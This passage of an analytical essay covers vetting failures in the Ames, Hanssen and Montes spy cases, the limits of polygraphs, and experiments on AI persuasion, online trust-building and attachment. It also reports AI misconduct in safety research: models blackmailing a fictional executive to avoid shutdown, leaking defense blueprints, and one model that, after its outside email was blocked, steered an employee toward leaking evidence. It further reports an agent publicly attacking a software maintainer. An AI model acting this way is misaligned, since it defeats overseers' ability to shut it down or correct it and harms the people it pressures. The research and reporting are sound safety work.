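Ames was 20 when he joined the CIA full-time as a clerk-typist. In his entry polygraph he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle. The background investigation ended in May 1962 and found nothing against him in police or credit records, although Washington police had arrested him for drunkenness that April. Knowing about the arrest would have given investigators little reason to expect him to sell secrets 23 years later.

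Hanssen looked better on paper. He had a master's degree in business, was a certified public accountant and had served four years in the Chicago police. He also had low self-esteem and a lifelong fascination with espionage, neither of which came out when he applied to the FBI. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General thinks these traits probably did more to make him a spy than anything that happened to him at the bureau. If that is right, part of the cause was there when he applied, but it would have been very hard to use in vetting, because many people are fascinated by espionage and never sell a secret.

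The FBI investigated Montes in 1980 for her job at the Justice Department, in one of her two entry checks. The people it interviewed described her as loyal and very moral. The Cubans recruited her four years later, and there is no reason to think these people were wrong.

By the time Ana Montes applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in June 1985, she had already made a secret trip to Cuba. The DIA, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, did not routinely give applicants polygraph tests or psychological assessments. It let her see compartmented intelligence before it had finished a new background investigation, relying mainly on a five-year-old investigation and a security interview.

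She also lied on her application. She said she had a master's degree, but Johns Hopkins didn't award it until 1988. She admitted using something, apparently a drug, once in 1979, but she had actually used it in 1982, while she was a government employee. Neither lie had anything to do with Cuba. A more careful check would have shown that she was dishonest, and she might not have been hired, but it would not have shown that she was a spy.

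Montes's loyalty came up in the new investigation because she had openly opposed American policy in Nicaragua. She replied that as a citizen she had a right to disagree with her government. In July 1986 the DIA's security staff apparently took the matter to the agency's lawyers and then dropped it. The decision to drop it is hard to criticize, because many loyal Americans shared her views, and refusing all of them clearances would have been unfair and caught very few spies.

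### Signs that nobody reported

Ames's drinking and spending were common knowledge at the CIA's office in Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989. One supervisor recalled he was drunk about three times a week. Colleagues knew that he and his wife, Rosario, had phone bills of $5,000 a month, and one called their spending "blatantly excessive." Others noticed him asking about cases that had nothing to do with his job. One of his subordinates suspected he wasn't reporting all his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. She searched the office database and concluded that she was right, but didn't tell any senior manager.

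Ames's superiors knew about some of this but rarely put it in his file. In 1987 he got drunk at an embassy reception, passed out in the street and woke up in a hospital. His boss gave him an embarrassed talking-to and made no official record. After a similar incident in Mexico City a few years earlier, a supervisor had recommended that the CIA assess him for alcohol abuse. Ames had one counseling session, and his next supervisors, who put him in charge of counterintelligence for Soviet operations, never heard about the problem.

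Ames later said that the directorate had many worse drinkers. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if it was true, his drinking would hardly have distinguished him from his colleagues.

Hanssen left his clearest traces in the FBI's computerized case system, where he ran thousands of searches that his job didn't require. He searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians to see whether the FBI was investigating him, and those searches would have been very hard to explain innocently. From 1995 the system could record who had searched for what, but nobody reviewed those records unless someone had already made an allegation.

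Robert Hanssen put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The FBI never asked him to fill in a financial disclosure form, and he told the inspectors that doing so would have deterred him more than any other measure. But people can lie on these forms. Aldrich Ames had a notarized letter ready that described the cash for his house as a gift from his mother-in-law, and nobody asked to see it.

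Montes gave her colleagues much less to notice. She lived modestly and memorized secrets instead of carrying papers out. She assumed the DIA could trace her computer use, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her work. An audit of her searches would probably have found nothing suspicious, although the same kind of audit would have exposed Hanssen.

### Warnings that led nowhere

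The first warning about Ames came in November 1989, when a CIA employee told the agency's Counterintelligence Center that Ames, who had seemed to have little money before his posting to Rome, was now living far beyond his means. The warning was well informed, because the employee knew that the CIA had lost many of its Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986, that Ames had known about those cases, and that his wife Rosario's family wasn't rich.

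The center gave the tip to the one investigator it had working on the losses. He found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house, apparently without a mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury sent the investigator records of three large transactions, including cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986. He then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to follow other leads. He didn't put his concerns in writing until December 1990, when he asked for a new background investigation and a polygraph.

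The background investigation was thorough. One colleague told the investigators that he didn't think Ames was a spy but wouldn't be surprised if it came out one day that he was. But the results reached the CIA's security office on April 12, 1991, the day Ames took his polygraph, so the examiner didn't have them. Ames passed after a second session. In July an officer in Bogotá reported, on very little information, that Rosario's family was well connected and financially stable. The investigators put the inquiry on hold that fall.

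A joint CIA and FBI team finally put the evidence together. In 1991 it listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and chose 29 of them, including Ames, to examine more closely. The following year it obtained his bank records and found that many of his deposits coincided with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat in 1985 and 1986.

The delay is easier to understand because Ames was not the only person who seemed suspicious. In 1988 a CIA employee had reported another officer in the same division for spending more than his salary. That officer also had trouble with polygraphs and had known about some of the lost cases. A year-long investigation showed that the money came from his spouse's inheritance. He was innocent, though the tip about him closely resembled the tip about Ames. His case may have made Ames's story about a rich wife easier to believe. In a related search of another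 CIA office, the investigator had ten suspects and complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that none stood out.

Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, was also an FBI agent. In August 1990 he heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in cash in a dresser drawer, and he told a supervisor in Chicago about the cash and his other concerns. Wauck and the supervisor remember the conversation differently, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General believes that Wauck said enough to justify a follow-up. The supervisor dismissed his concerns, partly because the FBI had no procedure for passing on such reports.

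Three years later, Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The officer refused his package, and the Russians, who apparently took the approach for an official provocation, complained to the US government. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the bureau's computers, but failed to identify him.

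Robert Hanssen's only reinvestigation came in 1996, after 20 years at the FBI. The FBI later admitted that the reinvestigation had raised red flags that nobody resolved. The investigators couldn't see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They didn't interview him, and they spoke mainly to people he had named. Meanwhile, the bureau was convinced that the spy it was looking for worked at the CIA. It pursued an innocent CIA officer for years, treated the officer's sometimes ambiguous behavior as evidence of spying, and asked the Justice Department whether it could prosecute him.

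The DIA had its first chance to act against Montes in 1991, when she admitted during a routine reinvestigation that she had earlier given false answers. A reviewer thought she was inclined to "twist the truth" and was still concerned about her honesty, but considered the deception too old to justify action. The agency renewed her access. A few months later she requested her security file under the Privacy Act, photographed the investigators' reports and gave the pictures to the Cubans.

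The colleague who reported Montes in April 1996 was right to suspect her, but he had little evidence. That February, Cuba had shot down two small planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before the shootdown, Montes had arranged for officials to meet members of a research group who had just returned from Cuba, and one of the group soon said publicly that Washington shared the blame. The colleague suspected that Cuba had arranged all this to influence American opinion. He had also heard secondhand that during the crisis Montes took a phone call, became upset and left work early.

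A DIA investigator questioned Montes in November and interviewed other people who knew about the meeting. They confirmed her account, and he couldn't substantiate the suspicion, which rested only on a set of coincidences and her known political opinions. The seven-month delay was poor, but he did investigate, unlike the supervisor who heard Wauck's report.

### The polygraph dispute

A polygraph records physical reactions such as breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions, and an examiner looks for signs of deception. Project Slammer's interim report called the polygraph the "consistently most effective" security measure and said the study's subjects regarded other measures as mere inconveniences. The Intelligence Community Staff did not explain whether "effective" meant that the test caught spies or frightened them. The study could not have included spies who kept passing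 polygraphs and were never discovered.

Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. In 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said his job involved recruiting people and he worried about someone approaching him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, ran the questions again and passed him. When the FBI reviewed the charts in 1993, it concluded that nobody had resolved his deceptive reaction to that question and that he had also reacted deceptively to questions about disclosing secrets.

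During a polygraph test in 1991, Ames reacted to a question about concealing foreign contacts, and the examiner stopped the test as incomplete. Four days later, with a different examiner, he did not react. The first examiner wrote that he didn't think Ames was a spy but was not fully convinced "because of the money situation." Ames said the KGB had not trained him to beat the test and had only told him to relax.

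Several current and former CIA examiners blamed their colleagues, rather than the polygraph, for missing Ames. They argued that the examiners had been too friendly, so Ames wasn't afraid of being found out and didn't show the physical reactions the test relies on. They may be right, but a test that fails when the examiner is friendly will fail fairly often, and one can explain away any missed spy afterwards by finding fault with the session.

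Montes passed the only polygraph she took at the DIA, and Hanssen never took one at the FBI. After Ames's arrest, FBI managers proposed random polygraphs for employees, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared that innocent people would fail. The FBI introduced the tests after Hanssen's arrest.

In 2003 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. Most of the research concerned specific events, such as a known theft, and the panel expected the test to do worse when an examiner asks whether someone has ever passed secrets. In the panel's example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, a fairly accurate test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the agency set the test to fail only about 40 innocent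 people, eight of the spies would pass.

Later reviews have disagreed about the polygraph's accuracy. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research again in 2019 and found that its quality had changed little and that the panel's conclusions still held. Charles Honts and colleagues reached a more favorable view in 2021, but they also studied tests about specific events, which provide little evidence about routine screening.

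The best argument for the polygraph is that it may deter people even if it is inaccurate. Ames said he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would have to take a test the next year. Polygraphs can also lead people to confess. In 1983 the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, a trainee bound for Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during one. But Howard was so bitter about losing his job that he went to the KGB.

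A polygraph test can also do harm when a spy passes it. Passing one in 1986 made Ames less anxious, and investigators became less suspicious of him because he passed another in 1991.

### Looking for 40 spies among four million people

Spies are so rare that even a much better test would flag mostly innocent people. If 40 of 4 million cleared people are spies, a test that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 36 spies and about 40,000 innocent people. If each person flagged took an investigator a week to look into, 800 investigators would need a year to finish.

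Testing the flagged people a second time would leave about 32 spies and 400 innocent people still flagged, but only if the second result did not depend on the first. In practice, someone who was nervous the first time would probably be nervous again.

The same test would be far more useful once investigators had narrowed the search. If one of the 198 people on the joint team's list was a spy, the test would very probably flag the spy, along with about two innocent people. The team planned to polygraph only those on the list who had not taken a test since 1985. That excluded Ames, who had passed one a few months earlier.

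### What continuous vetting can see

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations after the Hanssen case and followed up on them in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). The office credited the FBI with setting up a unit to look for spies in its own ranks, but found that the bureau had still not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behavior by employees, Fox News reported.

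By mid-2026, continuous vetting had replaced nearly all periodic reinvestigations. It searches records on criminal activity, terrorism, suspicious financial activity, credit, foreign travel and clearance status, along with other public records. When a search finds something, staff decide whether it is about that person and serious enough to investigate.

An automatic search might well have helped with Ames, since it could have produced an alert within months of his first payment from the KGB. The Treasury had records of his cash deposits from 1985 and 1986, but the CIA didn't ask for them until somebody reported him. Somebody would still have had to follow up an alert, and the growing backlog suggests that this could take a while. Most alerts presumably concern ordinary debts and arrests.

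Continuous vetting would have been less useful against Hanssen, who left his most incriminating traces on the FBI's own computers. Agencies monitor their computers through separate insider-threat programs. That monitoring has limits too, because people can copy secrets by hand, as Nathan Laatsch did while working in one of these programs. Montes would probably have triggered no alerts, since she took no money, stayed out of trouble with the police and hid her illicit travel.

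It is too early to tell from the newest case how well the system works. On November 10, 2026, British police arrested Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner, a 41-year-old US Army officer at a NATO headquarters near Gloucester, on suspicion of spying for Russia. The suspected offenses were obtaining or disclosing protected information and assisting a foreign intelligence service (Nieberg, 2026, *Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia*). Tyner worked in human resources, and a US official said no information was believed to have reached the Russians (Miller and Cook, 2026, *U.S. soldier accused of spying for Russia identified*). The Kremlin denies any link to him.

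*US military takes custody of American soldier accused of spying for Russia* (Miller, 2026) reports that the soldier was in American military custody by November 17. Neither country appears to have charged him by then. The allegation is unproven, and these reports don't explain how investigators came to suspect him.

A private online relationship may leave nothing for continuous vetting to find. Messages on a personal phone don't show up in police, credit or travel records. If the handler pays a few hundred dollars at a time, or offers only friendship, there may be no suspicious transaction either. Investigators are allowed to look at a clearance holder's public social media posts, but a 2016 directive from the Director of National Intelligence forbids them to ask for passwords or log in to private accounts. This rule protects millions of innocent people from having the government read their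 messages.

Benjamin Bishop lied about his girlfriend, but he still had to request leave to visit her in Britain, and the form he falsified later became evidence against him. Someone who only exchanges messages never has to file a leave request to do so.

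## What experiments show about AI persuasion, trust and blackmail

An AI system could carry on a private relationship by message, which vetting can easily miss. No published experiment has tested whether an AI system can recruit a spy, and an ethics board would be very unlikely to approve one. The closest experiments measure whether AI can change people's opinions, get small favors from them or make them feel close to it. In other tests, AI systems had the chance to blackmail a fictional executive. Most of this work used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

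### Changing an opinion in one conversation

In the largest experiments, people rate a political statement before and after chatting with an AI that argues for one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points.

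Models were more persuasive the more checkable claims they made, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Some techniques closer to a recruiter's did worse than the plain instruction, including fitting the argument to the person's moral outlook and "deep canvassing," in which the persuader listens and draws out the other person's experiences. These results give little support to the wartime OSS's advice that officers suit the appeal to the man, at least for opinions about policy.

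Many of the claims were false. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when told to use facts and 78 percent of the time otherwise. But telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The best performers could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the typical conversation took 14 minutes.

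| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. An AI handler posing as a person would have to keep to the same limits, because long, instant replies would give it away. It would then be about as persuasive as a champion debater, which is still far more persuasive than most people who write to strangers online.

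These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after they had taken part. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A handler would not stop after one conversation, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations maintain or strengthen the effect.

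Changing an opinion about housing or immigration is also very different from deciding to spy. Someone who moves ten points on a survey scale risks nothing and can move back the next day. Most clearance holders presumably have much firmer views on espionage than survey participants have on housing policy, and good reason to be afraid of committing it.

### Why two studies seem to disagree about personal information

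Handlers spend months finding out what a person wants, so personal information should help an AI persuade people. The results of two well-known studies appear to conflict on how much it helps.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In some conditions the models also drew on nine demographic and political facts. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across all methods, and no method added more than one point.

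*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for ten minutes. Some opponents had information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 percent higher than in a debate between two humans.

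Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The 81 percent figure compares an AI that had personal information with a human who did not, so it mixes the effect of the information with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates its effect. The odds were 49 percent higher when GPT-4 had the information, but each group had only 150 debates, and the plausible range ran from a 3 percent fall to a 128 percent rise.

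The original article called that difference statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. The data are therefore consistent with an effect as small as Hackenburg's or a much larger one.

The different units also make the gap look wider. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters by 0.36 on a five-point scale, or roughly nine points on a 100-point scale. In the 2026 experiments, newer models that relied on facts about the issue beat ordinary people by a similar margin, 8.2 points.

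There may still be a real difference between the studies. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so knowing something about the opponent might have helped it choose its points. Some of Hackenburg's models made more than 25 claims in a conversation, and a few of those were likely to appeal to almost anyone. This is a guess that neither study tested.

Other research on personalization is also divided. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a 2024 experiment, found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's political messages to people's attributes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with their critics that this result did not rule out effective personalization. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and cites one study in which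 messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

How strongly someone already feels may matter more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier evidence that personalization works on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong, personal ones. In the GPT-4 debates, the AI with personal information had no statistically significant advantage on the topics people felt most strongly about, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

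None of these studies gave an AI the kind of knowledge that handlers use. Tai Shen Kuo and John Walker used what they knew of people's money worries to decide what to offer them, whereas the AI in these experiments could only decide what to say. Six facts from a survey reveal much less about a person than months of conversation, so the small effect of using those facts is weak evidence about what an AI could do with knowledge gained over months.

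### Getting people to act

A recruiter needs people to do something, and changing their minds may not be the best way to get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

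The AI versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Letting the model combine all the other approaches worked best for getting signatures, raising signing by 23.7 points. Asking for gradually larger commitments, similar to the small steps in Burkett's account of recruitment, raised it by 20.6. But the gaps between the eight approaches were modest, so the results don't show that small steps are especially powerful.

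The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it made people more likely to sign mainly if they already supported it. It therefore worked largely by getting sympathetic people to act. An AI could similarly prompt a person to act who is already angry at an employer or attracted to a foreign cause, as Ana Montes was. An AI that influenced only such people would still be dangerous, though it would find few of them among millions of clearance holders.

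The result was similar for donations. In their comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional canvasser ask for a donation to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

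Telling people that an AI has something to sell may not protect them much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes a shopping experiment in which a persuasive chatbot got 55.5 percent of participants to choose a sponsored product, even though the researchers had labeled the sponsored products and told participants that the chatbot would promote some products. When a chatbot merely listed the sponsored products first, 26.8 percent chose one. Jinchao Wei also knew what his contact wanted and carried on, but he risked much more than the shoppers did because he could go to prison.

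All these actions were legal, took minutes and cost participants almost nothing. The researchers paid people to take part, so the AI had their attention from the start. A recruiter writing to strangers has to get their attention first, and many will never answer.

### A week of messages, then a request

One experiment came much closer to a handler's work because the AI built a relationship over several days before asking for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger becomes close to someone online over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. It compared an AI with human operators who played the same part.

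The 22 people who completed the experiment thought they were getting to know two other people over WhatsApp. One was an AI instructed to deny it if asked. For seven days, participants spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each partner. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, and both partners followed similar plans for building trust. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app.

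The AI persuaded 46 percent of participants to install its app, and the humans persuaded 18 percent. Participants also scored the AI higher on trust, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and connection, and was not significant for reliability. Participants sent the AI between 70 and 80 percent of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive." Some briefly suspected that it was an AI, usually because it knew so much.

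This is the best evidence that an AI can get people to do it a favor after a week of friendly conversation, but it is fragile. Only 22 people completed the study, and the difference in installations comes down to about six of them. Another ten enrolled but dropped out. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some participants may just have preferred one kind of app. The human operators were university employees with six hours of training who did the work as part of their jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that people who run these frauds full-time have more practice and more desperate reasons to succeed.

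The request was also very small. People often install apps on a friend's recommendation, and these participants knew they were in a university study, which probably made the request seem safe. Korbein Schultz's contact, by contrast, asked for documents that Schultz knew he was not allowed to share. A week is also much shorter than most relationships between handlers and sources.

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these fraud operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, nearly all of it by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. No interviewee described an operation that had fully automated trust-building. The main obstacle was that trafficked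 workers were still cheaper than AI.

Even where AI helped with the earlier work, the syndicates left the final stage, taking the victim's money, to senior staff. They thought it required improvising and reading the victim's mood carefully, and a mistake could waste weeks of effort. An intelligence service might divide the work the same way, using AI to befriend targets and an experienced officer to ask for secrets. But the syndicates' choice was not based on a failed trial of AI at the final stage, so it shows only what they trusted AI to do in 2025.

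Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them. Most of the messages were kind and ordinary, so a filter that looks for threats or obscenity would find nothing to flag. A handler's early messages to a clearance holder would probably look just as innocent.

### Attachment over several weeks

Many sources wanted to please their handlers, and some depended on them. Chatbot trials show how attached people become to an AI when it isn't trying to get anything from them.

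In the best-known trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and earned $100 for completing the study (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

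People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomized how people talked to the chatbot but not for how long, so this does not show that the chatbot caused these differences. Lonely people may have talked to it more.

In the randomized part of the trial, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. If that holds up, an AI that mainly helped someone with practical problems might become as hard to give up as one that asked about their feelings. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

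Trials of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, have had mixed results:

- In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an experiment from 2024, loneliness fell slightly over a week of daily sessions. It also fell in the control group, possibly because people felt that the researchers' daily check-ins were a sign of care.
- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion felt better than students without one. In another study that it covers, texting an AI every day relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.
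- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, because these users spent less time with other people.

The last result matters most for espionage. Sharon Scranage's handler deliberately cut her off from her colleagues, but an AI companion might isolate someone to a lesser degree just by taking up their evenings. The study can't rule out that people who were already withdrawing from others turned to an AI.

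Memory seems to affect how people see an AI more than how they feel. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes a trial that varied whether the AI could draw on earlier conversations and whether it acted as if it wanted a relationship. When the AI could use earlier chats, users were more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI is conscious. Memory had no measurable effect on their social and emotional health, or on how much they enjoyed using the AI. Relationship-seeking behavior did affect some measures of attachment.

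Some AI companions put pressure on their users. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that said they needed the user, called the relationship irreplaceable and made affection depend on how much the user put into it. One companion constantly asked its user for reassurance that she loved it. Users felt responsible for their companions and found it hard to leave. Charney and Wilder describe a similar dynamic between handlers and sources, although these companions had nothing comparable to a threat of exposure. The interviews can't establish how common this pressure is.

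The trials that measured attachment show that some people grow fond of a chatbot or come to rely on it within weeks. The AI in those trials never asked for anything that would have harmed the user or anyone else, so we don't know what these people would do to keep access to it. A high score on a dependence questionnaire is weak evidence that someone would commit a crime. The participants also knew they were talking to an AI. An AI handler might hide what it is, and a source who found out might feel betrayed and stop cooperating, or might not care.

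### Blackmail in simulations

Experiments on compromise, the C in MICE, test what an AI will do rather than how a person responds to it. The best-known example is *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the experiment, a model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American interests. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with one that had different goals. They also showed that he was having an affair.

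Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but most of the 16 did so at least some of the time. Over 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. A few models rarely did, including GPT-4o at 15 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick never did with the same instructions. Anthropic found no blackmail in control runs, where the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's goals.

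A second scenario placed models at a military contractor, where a competitor asked them for confidential defense blueprints. Some models leaked the blueprints. They were behaving like sources rather than handlers, since they had legitimate access and gave away secrets to serve their own goals.

The blackmail scenario can be criticized as contrived, and Anthropic concedes much of this. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail would look like the only way out. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. When ethical options were available, the models preferred them. The company knew of no similar case in real use and thought these exact scenarios unlikely to occur. The 96 percent rate therefore applies to one carefully constructed scenario and is not an estimate of how often the model would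 blackmail anyone elsewhere.

Later research by the same company partly supports the critics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But this explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a story could still send a real threat. In one of the original experiments, Claude also misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said the situation was a test.

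Newer models misbehave much less often in these scenarios. Training a model on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced its misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why declining was right, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

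A low score can also mislead, because training on the test can hide a problem without removing it. After training on scenarios like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios in 48 runs with several models, and no model chose blackmail or espionage. In some of the blackmail runs, the model ran out of space while still explaining its refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios, since newer models may have seen the published ones in training.

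In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios, and one resembles recruitment more than the blackmail test does. Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, where it found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate the safety of a new model. It raised the problem with its superiors, who told it to drop the matter. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

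The model then considered which employees might help. In its private reasoning, it described a junior researcher called Jenny as "scared but possibly willing to act." It shared evidence with her and told her that a human could pass its documentation to people outside the company. The researchers had instructed the simulated employees never to suggest a leak, so the idea came from the model. It picked out a person with access, judged how willing she was and gave her a way to act, which is close to the early stages of the CIA's recruitment cycle.

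The simulation differed from espionage in important ways. The model's concern was legitimate, Jenny contacted it several times on her own, and the information would have gone to safety auditors rather than a foreign power. Another AI played Jenny, so the simulation can't show whether a real employee would have gone along. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for striking failures, so their examples show what a model can do but not how often it would do it.

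In one real case, an AI agent put pressure on a volunteer who helped maintain matplotlib, a widely used piece of software. After he rejected the agent's contribution, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent used a public attack rather than a threat to reveal a secret, but nobody had set up the situation as a test.

The blackmail experiments measure only whether a model will send a threat, because Kyle, the fictional target, could not report it, call the model's bluff or give in. A threat meant to delay a shutdown by an afternoon has succeeded once it does so. Threats work less well on a source who has to keep copying secrets for months, as CIA officers are taught in training.

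## Could an AI do a handler's work?

Threats are only a small part of what handlers do. A handler finds someone with access, notices when that person is in trouble and stays in touch for months or years. The handler also makes each step seem acceptable, assigns tasks, pays and offers protection. An AI could do much of this just by talking, but talking can't supply money or a safe country to flee to. A state using an AI has both. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, would have to get them from someone else or pretend to have them if it were recruiting for its own ends. No public case shows an AI recruiting a clearance holder by itself, either for a state or for its own ends.

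### The plan for a digital case officer

The most detailed public argument that AI could do this work is *The Digital Case Officer*, published in 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. It is about recruiting foreigners for the United States. SCSP expects AI to identify possible sources, study their motives and run hundreds of developing conversations at once under invented identities. In the opening scene, which a language model wrote, an AI in 2028 flags a foreign researcher who seems unhappy with national research policy and chats with the researcher on a message board for about a week. A human officer then takes over and arranges a meeting.

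SCSP wants humans to keep deciding whom to target, whether to recruit them and which risky tasks to give them. Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, has described a similar future in which teams of officers manage teams of AI agents, according to *Spies adopt AI but doubts arise about its reliability*.

An AI could easily hold hundreds of conversations, since chatbots already talk with millions of people. It is much less certain that those conversations would produce sources. SCSP reports no trial of this, and it describes its most ambitious examples as what might be possible "if technology were the only limit."

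SCSP is also trying to get intelligence agencies to adopt AI. It urges them to start pilot projects and warns that they could become irrelevant otherwise. Its contributors include two people from Anthropic and Aaron Brown, the founder of Lumbra, which builds AI agents for intelligence work (Station HYPO, *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide*, 2025). Several others used to work for the CIA. SCSP concludes that agencies need far more AI but will always need case officers. That conclusion suits both the AI companies and the former CIA employees, which is a reason to look for outside support before accepting it.

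### Does the bond have to be human?

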